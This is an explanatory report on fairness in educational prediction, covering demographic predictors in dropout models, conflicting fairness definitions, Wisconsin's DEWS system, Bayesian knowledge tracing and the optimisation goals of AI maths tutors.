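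Postcode is a pure proxy in this example, because living in the South does not itself cause a student to drop out. Baker and colleagues distinguish proxies from mediating variables, which themselves affect the outcome. For instance, poverty may cause absences, but missing school makes any student more likely to drop out, and a school can help reduce absences. Many predictors are partly proxies and partly mediating variables. A suspension usually reflects some behaviour, but some administrators suspend Black students for behaviour they would overlook in White students.

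Recent work outside education shows a similar pattern in real data. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) compares models with and without race for patients in treatment for opioid addiction. In one type of model, the false positive rate was 57% for Black patients and 30% for White patients when race was a predictor, and 47% and 32% when it wasn't. Accuracy barely changed. Real differences in how long patients stayed in treatment could explain part of the remaining gap, as could proxies for race. Partly because of such proxies, *Fairness Theatre* keeps age and gender among its predictors. *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025) describes a system that leaves out race and religion and uses facts about a student's area instead, but acknowledges that these facts may correlate with unmeasured forms of discrimination.

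In the largest direct test in education, removing protected attributes from the models made almost no difference. In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec used records of 93,457 residential and 24,198 online students at a US public university to compare models with and without four attributes: gender, financial need, being the first in the family to attend college, and belonging to an underrepresented minority. For residential students, both versions were right 83.9% of the time and identified 54.1% of those who didn't return the next autumn. Predicting that everyone would return would have been right 83.1% of the time. For online students, accuracy was 75.8% with the attributes and 75.6% without. The gaps in the models' performance between groups also hardly changed.

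Proxies don't seem to be the main reason. When the researchers tried to predict the four attributes from the other predictors, they had some success only with gender. The attributes had little to do with dropping out at this university. For example, among the residential students in the test, 17.9% of first-generation students left, compared with 13.5% of others. The result may not hold at universities where race was a high-impact predictor.

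### Whether to use demographic predictors

Yu and colleagues nevertheless favour including the attributes, because this slightly changed how the model ranked students by risk. Among the 6,939 online students in the test, those with low financial need moved up the risk list by about 105 places on average, and those with high need moved down by 60. This may be because the other predictors overstated the risk for poorer students, and the model could correct for that once it included the attributes. Yu and colleagues also argue that deliberately leaving race out can amount to a "colorblind" ideology, which ignores unequal conditions.

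Baker and colleagues, by contrast, argue against using race as a predictor, mainly because an adviser can act on absences or late assignments but not on a student's race. Training tends to drop predictors that add no new information, so a model that includes race may give less weight to absences, which an adviser could address. If the school starts to serve Black students better, the model may also keep lowering their predicted results because of how earlier cohorts did.

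Broad categories also describe some students poorly. In Seattle, nearly 40% of students recorded as Black or African-American speak a language other than English at home, and a model that relies on the category will treat them like everyone else in it. A wealthy White student who is failing classes may get a reassuring score and no help. A model can fail small groups even when it has no category for them. Suppose Black and Native American students both receive harsh punishments for minor offences, but only the Black students are numerous enough for the model to use their race. Race may then replace suspensions as a predictor, and the model will miss Native American students it could have identified from their suspensions.

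The evidence is mixed on whether including attributes such as race makes predictions more accurate. Baker and colleagues cite one study in which models predicted college grades substantially better when they included race, though those models had fewer other predictors than Yu and colleagues used. Gándara and colleagues cite another, from Virginia's community colleges, in which leaving out such attributes changed performance by less than 1%.

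For scores that advisers read, Baker and colleagues seem to have the better case. The results from Yu and colleagues suggest that a college may lose very little by leaving the attributes out, and a shift of 60 places in a list of nearly 7,000 seems too small a benefit to justify telling an adviser that a student is at risk partly because of race. The charge of colour-blindness is a good objection to a college that stops recording race, but Baker and colleagues want colleges to keep the data and use it to check whether the model works equally well for each group. The case for inclusion is stronger where the same grades or test scores predict different results for different groups, since a model without race would then systematically misjudge some students. A college can test for this by building both versions and comparing their errors, at least for its larger groups. The University of Central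 Florida had only 60 American Indian and Alaska Native students among 56,763, too few for a reliable comparison.

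## Conflicting definitions of a fair risk score: dropout prediction in Wisconsin

Comparing a model's errors between groups requires deciding which errors to count and which students to count them among. Different choices give different definitions of a fair score, and an imperfect score cannot satisfy them all when groups have different dropout rates. Wisconsin labelled its middle school students by dropout risk for about a decade. Journalists reported that the system raised too many false alarms about Black and Hispanic students, while academics warned that it could miss non-White students who needed help.

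### Three definitions of fairness

A risk score is calibrated if it means the same thing in every group. If a score is calibrated, about 30% of Black students with a score of 30% fail to graduate on time, and so do about 30% of White students with that score. Without calibration, a counsellor would have a reason to read the same score differently depending on a student's race.

Error-rate parity requires groups to have equal false positive rates (the share of eventual graduates flagged) and equal false negative rates (the share of non-graduates missed). The idea is that students who will graduate should run the same risk of being wrongly flagged, whichever group they belong to.

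Statistical parity, or equal selection rates, only requires the system to flag the same share of each group, regardless of which students later drop out.

Suppose Hillside and Riverside now have 1,000 students each, and 200 students in Hillside and 400 in Riverside will not graduate on time. A system gives every student a risk score of either 60% or 10% and flags those with 60%.

| | Hillside | Riverside |
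|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score of 60%) | 200 | 600 |
| Flagged and will not graduate | 120 | 360 |
| Not flagged (score of 10%) | 800 | 400 |
| Not flagged and will not graduate | 80 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 80 of 800 = 10% | 240 of 600 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 80 of 200 = 40% | 40 of 400 = 10% |

The score is perfectly calibrated. But among students who will graduate, those in Riverside are four times as likely to be flagged as those in Hillside, and among students who will not graduate, those in Hillside are four times as likely to be missed as those in Riverside.

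The district could try to give Riverside the same error rates as Hillside. The system would then flag 60% of Riverside's 400 non-graduates and 10% of its 600 graduates, or 240 + 60 = 300 students. Of these, 80% would not graduate, compared with 60% of the flagged students in Hillside, so a flag would indicate a higher risk in Riverside.

Equal selection rates cause a different problem, which is that fewer flags go to students who will not graduate. If the system flags 400 students in each neighbourhood, it moves 200 flags from Riverside to Hillside. In Riverside, 120 of those flags had gone to students who will not graduate. In Hillside only 20 do, because everyone with a high score there already has a flag. Equal rates therefore make little sense for tutoring, though they may make sense for college places or jobs.

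### Why no imperfect score can satisfy everyone

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the conflict is general. They express error-rate parity in terms of average scores: non-graduates should have the same average score in both groups, and so should graduates. Let p be the share of a group that will not graduate, x the average score of those students, and y the average score of the students who will. If the score is calibrated, the average across the whole group equals p:

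px + (1 − p)y = p

which rearranges to

y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side is the same, so p must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x is 1 and y is 0. In the example, the average risk score for non-graduates is 40% in Hillside and 55% in Riverside, and for graduates it is 15% and 30%. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting both conditions only if the dropout rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The result holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to a counsellor who estimates risks by hand.

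Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar result for flags:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the share of flagged students who will not graduate. If PPV and FNR are the same in both neighbourhoods, Riverside's FPR has to be about 2.7 times Hillside's, because p / (1 − p) is 0.67 in Riverside and 0.25 in Hillside.

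Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be rated high risk. Defenders of the score replied that it was calibrated. Both sides were right about the numbers. A calibrated score could still produce these unequal error rates because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the White defendants.

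Researchers on educational testing had already debated much of this. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the debate to Anne Cleary, who in the 1960s called a test biased if it consistently predicted too high or too low a result for some group. Robert Thorndike objected that this ignored how many people from each group a college would select. He wanted the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed to be the same for every group. In 1971 Richard Darlington proved that the two definitions conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is unrelated to group, the same two exceptions Kleinberg and colleagues found 45 years later. By 1976 researchers had also defined full error-rate parity. The research then largely stopped, because nobody could say which definition to prefer. Robert Linn, one of the participants, had concluded that values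 were implicit in the models and needed to be argued about openly.

Newer papers describe many ways to adjust scores to reduce gaps between groups. McConvey and colleagues tried six of them on their Ontario records, leaving the underlying model unchanged, as a college that buys its software would have to. The adjustments moved errors from some groups to others and did not consistently reduce them. Two of the methods favoured groups that were already doing well, because the researchers' versions identified disadvantaged groups by their size.

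### How Wisconsin labelled its students

Wisconsin has one of the highest graduation rates in the United States, at around 90%, and some of the widest racial gaps in graduation. According to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, 94% of White students, 82% of Hispanic students and 71% of Black students graduated on time in 2022. The state's Department of Public Instruction launched the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012 to help close these gaps.

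*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports that the department trained new models every year on the five most recent cohorts whose outcomes it knew. For example, the model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 was trained on students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. The models used more than 40 predictors. These included the student's race, gender, disability, eligibility for free or reduced-price lunch, test scores, attendance, suspensions and changes of school. They also included the size of the student's year group, its average test scores and the percentage of its students who were not White.

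Unlike Rosa's risk score, the DEWS score was lower for students at higher risk, because it was the predicted chance of graduating on time, from 0 to 100. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* gives the rule for turning the score into a label. Each score had a margin of error, typically about 3 points. A student was labeled high risk (red) if the score plus the margin was below 78.5, low risk (green) if the score minus the margin was above 78.5, and moderate risk (yellow) otherwise. About 11% of students got a red label each year and 6% a yellow one.

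The department had chosen the threshold of 78.5 early on so that each category would contain a suitable number of students, much as Rosa's district based its threshold on its number of counsellors. Schools could choose a different threshold. The department advised them to attend to red-labelled students first but did not require it. The main users were the counsellors who received new ninth-graders.

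### What The Markup and the academics counted

The Markup reported that DEWS was wrong about nearly three-quarters of the students it predicted would not graduate on time. Perdomo and colleagues similarly found that just under 70% of students with red labels graduated on time. But they regard the labels as informative because the figure was 83% for yellow labels and nearly 97% for green.

A red label meant a less than 78.5% chance of graduating, so even a perfect estimate would put red labels on many students who go on to graduate. Calling those labels "wrong" is misleading. Students with red labels have about ten times the risk of those with green labels, but the red label misses many students who don't graduate on time. By these figures, about 68 of every 1,000 students would not graduate on time. Roughly half of those 68 would have red labels, and more than a third would have green ones.

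The Markup also reported that the system was wrong significantly more often about Black and Hispanic students than about White students. Perdomo and colleagues, however, found the predictions more accurate for non-White students. When they compared students' scores with actual graduation rates, the scores were too pessimistic for everyone, but more so for White students. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, White students scored around 35 and non-White students closer to 60. The department had told schools that students with a score of 60 resembled earlier students who graduated 60% of the time, which was untrue for both groups.

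This greater accuracy could work against non-White students. A school that starts with the lowest scores and works upwards will reach the White student with a score of 35 before the non-White student with a score of 60, though their real risk is the same. Perdomo and colleagues found this pattern across the whole range of scores. They could not tell whether it had widened any gap in graduation. The same problem affected low-income students and students with disabilities.

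| Claim | Students compared | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong nearly three-quarters of the time (The Markup) | Those predicted not to graduate on time | Share who graduated on time |
| Wrong more often for Black and Hispanic students (The Markup) | As worded, those predicted not to graduate; more plausibly, those who graduated | Share whom the system got wrong |
| More accurate for non-White students (Perdomo and colleagues) | Those with the same score | Distance between the score and the actual graduation rate |
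| White students ranked ahead for help (Perdomo and colleagues) | Those with the same actual graduation rate | Difference in scores |

Whether the two racial findings conflict depends on what The Markup meant by the claim in the second row. If it meant that red-labelled Black and Hispanic students graduated more often than red-labelled White students, the claim is hard to reconcile with Perdomo and colleagues' finding that non-White students graduated less often than White students with the same score. If it meant that the system wrongly flagged a larger share of Black and Hispanic graduates than of White graduates, which seems likelier, the findings do not conflict. In the example, a perfectly calibrated score still wrongly flagged a larger share of Riverside's graduates.

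On that reading, correcting one unfairness would worsen the other. Suppose the department recalibrated the scores and still gave red labels to 11% of students. Some labels would move from White students to non-White students at equal or greater risk. Some of those newly labelled students would graduate anyway, so the gap in false alarms would grow.

Which definition should take priority depends on what a school does with a red label. When a school uses the label to offer help, students at equal risk have an equal claim to it, so the miscalibration that Perdomo and colleagues found looks like the more serious fault. But The Markup found that middle schools in Racine had once used DEWS to choose students for a programme that included sending disruptive children to a separate classroom. Wrongly flagging a student who is on track to graduate is harmful there, so a higher false positive rate for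 Black students matters a great deal. The department published one score for both uses and had little control over which a school chose.

A department spokesperson told The Markup that the analysis was not racist and that it was "math that reflects our systems". This fairly describes the difference in dropout rates, but it doesn't explain why the scores misjudged White and non-White students by different amounts. Perdomo and colleagues point out that known statistical methods could have reduced that error.

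### Whether a red label helped anyone graduate

Perdomo and colleagues also tested whether the labels improved graduation rates. Red-labelled students had worse prospects to begin with, so comparing them with other students would not show the label's effect. The researchers instead used a regression discontinuity design, which treats a cut-off as a substitute for random assignment. A student whose score plus margin came to 78.4 got a red label and one at 78.6 got a yellow label, though the two were otherwise much alike. Graduation rates normally rise smoothly with the score, so if students just below the cut-off graduate at a higher rate than those just above it, the red label is the likely cause.

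The main analysis covered 1,888 students within one point of the line, all in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year. Students on either side had similar attendance, family income and ethnicity, and there was no sign that anyone had manipulated scores to move students across the line. A red label instead of a yellow one raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 12. For yellow instead of green, the estimate was 2 points, with an interval from −3 to 7.

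The study leaves open whether DEWS affected graduation for students it labelled high risk, although The Markup reported that it had no effect. The data are compatible with no effect, with the estimated effect of 5 percentage points, and with twice that. An effect of 5 points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the estimate fell to 2.4 points when the researchers included students whose scores were up to two points from the cutoff, which is a reason not to put much weight on the 5-point estimate.

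The design measures only the effect of one colour over another for students near the line, so it provides little evidence about students with very low scores. If schools treated red and yellow labels alike, it would show no effect even if having the scores helped both groups. Many schools may have done little with either label. About two-thirds of districts logged on each year, but only 38% of the 80 districts that answered The Markup's informal survey said they used the predictions, and The Markup found that staff had received little training.

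Randomised trials elsewhere give some idea of the effects of early warning systems. Perdomo and colleagues describe a US Department of Education trial in 73 schools with about 38,000 students. After a year, schools with an early warning system had slightly less chronic absence, but no fewer suspensions or students with low grades, and many had struggled to implement the system. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

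A much larger trial in Guatemala found a clearer benefit. *Scalable early warning systems for school dropout prevention* (Haimovich, Vazquez and Adelman) reports that a programme costing less than $3 per student cut dropout by 1.3 percentage points in the schools assigned to it, and by 3 points in those that carried it out. The trial's registration, *Early Warning Systems for dropout prevention* (Adelman, Haimovich and Vazquez, 2019), states that some of the 4,000 schools received only training and a short manual, others also received a list of at-risk students, and a further group received the list along with reminders and public recognition for successful principals. Because the overall figure doesn't separate the effect of the list from that of the training, it isn't clear how much prediction contributed.

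### Directing help to schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues also ask whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained two models on about 160,000 eighth-graders and tested them on another 40,000. The first model used everything known about each student. The second used only facts about the school and district, such as average test scores, spending per pupil and local incomes, so it gave the same score to everyone in the same surroundings. Among the 11% of students whom each model ranked as most at risk, 61% of the first model's group graduated on time, compared with 68% of the second's.

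They conclude that help directed by either model would produce about the same number of extra graduates. The argument runs as follows.

1. The state can help a fixed share of students, here 11%, and wants as many as possible to graduate.
2. The help adds the same amount to any student's chance of graduating, unless the student was almost certain to graduate anyway. The amount is somewhere in the range from the regression discontinuity study, so at most about 12 points.
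3. Both models pick students with plenty of room to improve. None of those chosen by school and district had an individually predicted chance above 85%.

If the help raises graduation rates by 5 percentage points, about 220 more of the 4,400 students chosen from the test group will graduate, whichever model is used to choose them.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and there is little evidence for it. If help instead rescues one in eight of the students who would otherwise fail, the individual scores, which reach about 1,716 such students, would produce roughly 215 extra graduates. The school-level scores reach about 1,408 and would produce roughly 176, a loss of about 39 graduates, which is real but not huge. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that the school-level scores might instead produce more graduates, because the students they select have better attendance and test scores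 and may need only a little help. They found no sign that the label's effect varied between types of student, but their estimates for subgroups are too imprecise to be conclusive.

School-level targeting works as well as it does because Wisconsin is so segregated. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the students who leave without a diploma. More than two-thirds of the students at those five schools are Black or Hispanic, and over 90% qualify for free or reduced-price lunch. Students within a typical school have similar predicted chances of graduating, so adding individual details improves the predictions little once the school is known.

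The school-level model misses some struggling students in successful schools. About 10% of the test group had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to individual predictions, but were not in the school-level model's high-risk group. Perdomo and colleagues reply that these schools have more staff time for the few students who need it. This is plausible, but a student nobody has noticed may not get any of that time.

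They think the result might hold in similar Midwestern states such as Minnesota or Illinois, but they warn against applying it to places like New York City without further work. Evidence from Central America supports the warning. In *Predicting School Dropout with Administrative Data*, Adelman, Haimovich and colleagues built models for Guatemala and Honduras that identified 80% of the sixth-graders who would leave before lower secondary school. In a simulation in the World Bank's *Who will drop out of school?*, targeting individual students reduced misallocation by 30% to 80% compared with targeting poor municipalities or schools with high dropout. If misallocation means helping students who would have stayed anyway, the equivalent reduction in Wisconsin is about 10%, because the share of help going to those students falls from 68% to 61%.

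### The student as the thing to fix

A risk score for each child carries an implicit value assumption that the student is what needs to change. A counsellor who opens a list of names flagged red can offer tutoring or ring a parent. She can't reduce class sizes or hire a chemistry teacher, and nothing on the list suggests that anyone should. Liu and colleagues argue more generally that prediction usually serves to ration a limited resource, when providing more of it might do more for the policy's aim.

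In 2011, The Markup reports, Wisconsin's education department asked for $20 million for "Every Child a Graduate", a grant programme that would have sent money directly to struggling districts. Governor Scott Walker rejected it in a budget that cut nearly $800 million from state funding for public schools, and the department began piloting DEWS the following year. The state thus adopted a system for identifying struggling students partly because it had not funded the schools most of them attended. In *We're Not Living a Predicted Life*, Townsend (2023) and a fellow Wisconsin student argue that the state should have used figures like those from DEWS to improve schools in high-risk areas.

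Ranking schools instead would also involve value assumptions. It would favour places with concentrated disadvantage over struggling students elsewhere, and a parent in a prosperous suburb whose son is failing could reasonably object. In Wisconsin, the case for ranking schools still seems stronger. Ranking them uses information the state already publishes, does not label any child by race, and allows remedies, such as smaller classes, that no individual score can trigger. In *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, similarly argued to García Mathewson that using aggregate data where they are sufficient protects both privacy and civil rights. A state could also address both concerns by funding the five worst-performing schools and relying on teachers elsewhere to notice who has stopped attending.

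### What Wisconsin has done since

On 12 October 2023, about six months after The Markup's investigation, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction removed DEWS scores from school dashboards, along with those of a second system that predicted readiness for college and careers. In a letter to districts, the department called this a pause while it explored tools that would meet the current needs of staff and students, and it told schools to rely on local data in the meantime. The letter did not mention race or accuracy. In August 2026, the department still said on its website that it was evaluating the future of both systems.

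Wisconsin's on-time graduation rate reached a record high in 2024–25, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Wisconsin’s on-time graduation rates climb to record high* (2026). Most of those students were in eighth grade in 2020–21, when DEWS was still running, so the record rate is not evidence that schools manage better without the scores.

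## Optimisation goals and the ideas of education they assume

A counsellor in Wisconsin could ignore a red risk label, but tutoring software acts on its own estimates. It determines when a student has practised enough and which problem comes next, often before any teacher has looked. Its optimisation goal therefore affects students more directly than a risk score does.

Developers can't program software to make children understand fractions, so they have to replace that aim with something the software can record, such as right answers, and then with a quantity, such as the probability that the next answer will be right. They also have to decide how high a probability is enough. A record of right answers doesn't distinguish a child who can explain why a third is bigger than a quarter from one who has memorised a rule, and it doesn't show whether either will remember months later.

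### When a tutor moves a student on

Many maths programs use mastery learning, in which a student practises one skill until the software estimates that she knows it. The most common way of making the estimate is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, tested on simulated students. The method assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't, and it updates the probability that she knows it after every answer. After a right answer, the probability becomes

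P(L | right) = P(L)(1 − S) / [P(L)(1 − S) + (1 − P(L))G]

and after a wrong answer it becomes

P(L | wrong) = P(L)S / [P(L)S + (1 − P(L))(1 − G)]

The student may also have learned the skill from the problem itself, so the software then adds the chance of that:

new P(L) = P(L | answer) + (1 − P(L | answer))T

- P(L) is the estimated probability that the student knows the skill.
- S is the probability of a slip, meaning a wrong answer from a student who knows the skill.
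- G is the probability of a lucky guess from a student who doesn't.
- T is the probability of learning the skill from one problem.

When P(L) passes a threshold, typically 95%, the software declares mastery and moves on to something else.

Students learn at different speeds, but the software usually uses one value of T, the chance of learning the skill at each problem, for everyone. Doroudi and Brunskill simulated fast learners with a T of 30% and slow learners with a T of 5%. On average, a fast learner needs about 3 problems to learn the skill and a slow learner needs 20. Nobody knew the skill at the start, and both groups slipped and guessed 20% of the time. Fitting one model to a mixture of the two groups gave an estimated 7.1% chance that a student knew the skill at the start, with T at 9.6%, the guess rate G at 20.9% and the slip rate S at 20.3%.

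Suppose Nadia is a fast learner and Owen a slow one, and both get their first four problems right. After the first answer, the software calculates

0.071 × 0.797 / (0.071 × 0.797 + 0.929 × 0.209) = 0.226

and then adds the chance of learning, which gives 0.226 + 0.774 × 0.096 = 0.300, or 30%. The table continues the calculation. Its last two columns apply the same formulas with the true parameters for each kind of student.

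| Right answers in a row | Software's estimate for both (%) | Students like Nadia who know the skill (%) | Students like Owen who know the skill (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| 2 | 66 | 74 | 22 |
| 3 | 89 | 94 | 55 |
| 4 | 97 | 99 | 84 |

The software moves both students on after the fourth problem. Of the students like Owen with this record, 16% still don't know the skill and guessed all four answers. In the shared model, even getting the first problem wrong raises a student's estimated chance of knowing the skill, from 7.1% to 11.3%, because the assumed chance of learning outweighs the evidence of the wrong answer.

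Slow learners seldom start with four right answers, so the average error is smaller than this example suggests. Doroudi and Brunskill ran the shared model on 5,000 slow learners and 5,000 fast learners. It moved 5.5% of the slow learners on before they had learned the skill, compared with 0.3% of the fast learners. At that rate, a slow learner would finish a course of 20 skills with about one gap on average, and later topics may depend on the missing skill. When each group had its own model, the figures were 3.0% for slow learners and 2.0% for fast learners.

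Some programs use a simpler rule, moving students on after three right answers in a row. That rule failed 10.3% of slow learners and 0.9% of fast ones. Requiring five in a row almost eliminated the failures but raised the number of unnecessary problems per student from about four to ten. All these methods are still much better for slow learners than giving everyone the same number of problems. A fixed number would have to include about 46 unnecessary problems per student to get the gap as low as the shared model did.

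Separate models for slow and fast learners don't help if the software is based on a wrong assumption about how people learn. In another simulation, the software assumed that students learn a skill all at once, but they improved a little with each problem. When the software marked the skill as mastered, slow learners had a 49% chance of getting the next problem right and fast learners a 60% chance. Giving each group its own model left the gap at 11 points.

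### Equal predictions and unequal learning

Doroudi and Brunskill openly state their value assumption that a tutor is equitable if slow and fast learners end up knowing the same amount, however long it takes. *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla, 2022) considers time as well as knowledge. Its ideal tutor teaches every skill to every student using as few problems as possible.

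In the researchers' simulations, software tuned to fast learners taught them 97% of 20 skills but taught slow learners only 64%. Raising the threshold from 95% to 99.8% brought slow learners up to 95%, but fast learners then had to do about 175 problems instead of 121. The researchers' model, which estimates each student's learning speed as the student works, taught both groups about 97% of the skills, with 120 problems for each fast learner and 493 for each slow one. A school with fixed maths hours would have to find time for each slow learner's extra 373 problems, perhaps by dropping some topics or taking the student out of art, and the software can't determine whether that is worth it.

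Tschiatschek and colleagues also show that a common test of bias, comparing how accurately a model predicts different groups' answers, can miss unequal learning. In their simulation, a model predicted answers equally well for two groups, scoring 67 for each on the scale Dang and colleagues used for Eedi, where guessing scores 50. A tutor using that model taught one group 75% of the skills and the other 29%. The example is artificial, with parameters chosen to make the point, but it proves that equal predictive accuracy doesn't guarantee equal teaching.

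The errors are smaller in data from real classrooms. In *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, Stinar, Lee and colleagues used records of 8,549 students from MATHia, a maths tutor with more than 500,000 users in US schools, to compare the quarter of students with the weakest estimated reading ability with everyone else. In 2021–22 the model predicted that the weaker readers would get 70.8% of first answers right, and they got 68.7%. It predicted 75.2% for the others, who got 77.6%. The model therefore slightly overestimated weaker readers and slightly underestimated stronger ones, as in the simulations.

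Stinar and colleagues emphasise the lower predictions for weaker readers more, with a gap of 26 percentage points for a skill involving exponents. A lower prediction gives a student more practice, so it isn't obviously harmful. But if Owen gets exponent problems wrong because he can't follow the English, more exponent problems are the wrong remedy, and a model with no estimate of his reading can't be used to choose a better one. Stinar and colleagues also cite research in which a lower mastery threshold led to more learning overall, because students reached more topics. Setting the threshold at 95% assumes that mastering a few skills is worth more than learning a larger number less securely.

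### Approval, right answers and later learning

Tutors that run on large language models have a different kind of goal. Developers adjust these models with reinforcement learning, which changes a model's behaviour to increase a numerical reward. The reward often comes from people's ratings of replies or from checking whether an answer is correct.

Suppose a student is stuck on a quadratic equation, and an AI tutor can either solve it in full or ask her which two numbers multiply to 12 and add to 7. She will probably prefer the full solution, so a reward based on her preference will probably favour it. A reward for correct answers will favour it too. If the question teaches her more, neither reward will measure the difference, because it will show only when she has to solve a similar equation alone.

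The best-known test of this difference, reported in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned about fifty classes, with nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11, to one of three conditions. In each of four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's maths, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. During practice, one group had textbooks and notes, another had an ordinary GPT-4 chat window, and the third had GPT-4 with instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. The hint version also had the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

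The table gives scores out of 100, calculated from the average without AI and the estimated effect of each version.

| | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4 chat | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4 with hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students with the ordinary chat did 48% better in practice than students without AI and 17% worse in the exam. Students whose tutor gave hints scored more than twice as high in practice as students without AI, a gain of 36 points, but did about the same in the exam. Practice scores would therefore be a poor optimisation goal even for this safer tutor.

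Student approval would be no better. Students who used the ordinary chat didn't think they had learned less, and those who had hints thought they had done significantly better in the exam than they would have without them. AI help also narrowed the gap between weak and strong students during practice, but not in the exam, which they took without it. A school that looked only at practice scores would therefore have overestimated its progress towards equality.

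The study is dated because it used GPT-4, which got the practice problems right only 51% of the time, and current models do far better at school maths. Bastani and colleagues think the main harm came from students using the chat as a "crutch", since their most common message was a request for the answer. If so, a more accurate model might do just as much damage, but their data don't establish this. For problems GPT-4 always got right, the estimated loss in the exam was 3.5 points, with a margin of error that included zero. The trial also doesn't separate the effect of the hints from that of the correct solutions, because the same students had both.

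### What newer trials add

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), published in November by Stanford's AI Hub for Education, counts 52 papers on generative AI in education that can test cause and effect, up from 20 in the hub's March review. Only five of the new studies of tools for students took place in US schools. Many trials report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out scores are. A gain of 0.1 SD moves an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

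*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports better results than those from Turkey. Undergraduates given access to AI while they learned a new topic had test scores 0.25 SD higher, and the gain was still there a week later. AI can evidently help people learn, at least over a week, when they use it to look for information.

Over a longer period in ordinary schools, the gains are smaller. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools of Khanmigo, an AI tutor that gives hints and questions but withholds answers. Students used it in daily remedial maths sessions alongside practice problems from Khan Academy, which makes Khanmigo. Their maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year, about what earlier research would predict for the same practice without AI. The most likely explanation is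 that students rarely asked the tutor for help. The median student sent it messages on a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the sessions in which the student made a mistake. Of students' messages, 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

Withholding answers may therefore keep students from relying on the tutor for them without persuading students to think aloud. In 2026 Khan Academy redesigned the program so that the tutor starts automatically, which should increase the number of conversations. That number would be a tempting optimisation goal, but more conversation doesn't necessarily mean more learning.

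Jing Liu, an education researcher at the University of Maryland, co-authored two studies from October 2026. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes the first, in which 6,000 Arizona middle school students had access to a maths tutor called Goblins. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher at the end of the year than similar students who used it less or not at all. More motivated students may have used it more, so this isn't good evidence that the tutor worked.

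In the other study, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned a course assistant running on GPT-4o to half of 30 instructors at Maryland in autumn 2025. The 30 instructors taught 2,379 students. Where both groups taught the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the assistant. Participation in online discussions, quizzes and assignments was 0.90 SD lower. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university as for other students. About 74% of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work.

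These figures are hard to take at face value. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that only about 15% of students with access used the assistant. If all the harm fell on users, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 SD to lower the average by 0.37 SD, which is implausible. Access to the assistant could instead have changed how instructors taught, or the 15 instructors who got it could have differed by chance from the 15 who didn't. The university's provost says the study has no clear findings, and the university has held back the wider launch.

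Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) covers a study in which AI tutors did worse than human teachers, partly because one tool struggled to give good feedback. The UK government still plans to offer AI tutoring to disadvantaged pupils, many of whom would otherwise have no tutor. The Tennessee program cost about $15 per student per year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars.

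### Rewarding a model for teaching

Since approval and right answers are poor goals, some researchers have tried to reward teaching directly. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small language model as a maths tutor by having it hold thousands of conversations with another language model that played the student. At the end of each conversation, the tutor earned a reward:

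r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1)λ

- r_sol is the share of the simulated student's attempts at the problem that are correct after the conversation.
- r_ped is 1 if every check by a further language model accepts the conversation as good teaching, and 0 otherwise. The checks cover whether the tutor gave the answer away and whether it was helpful.
- λ is the penalty for failing any of those checks.

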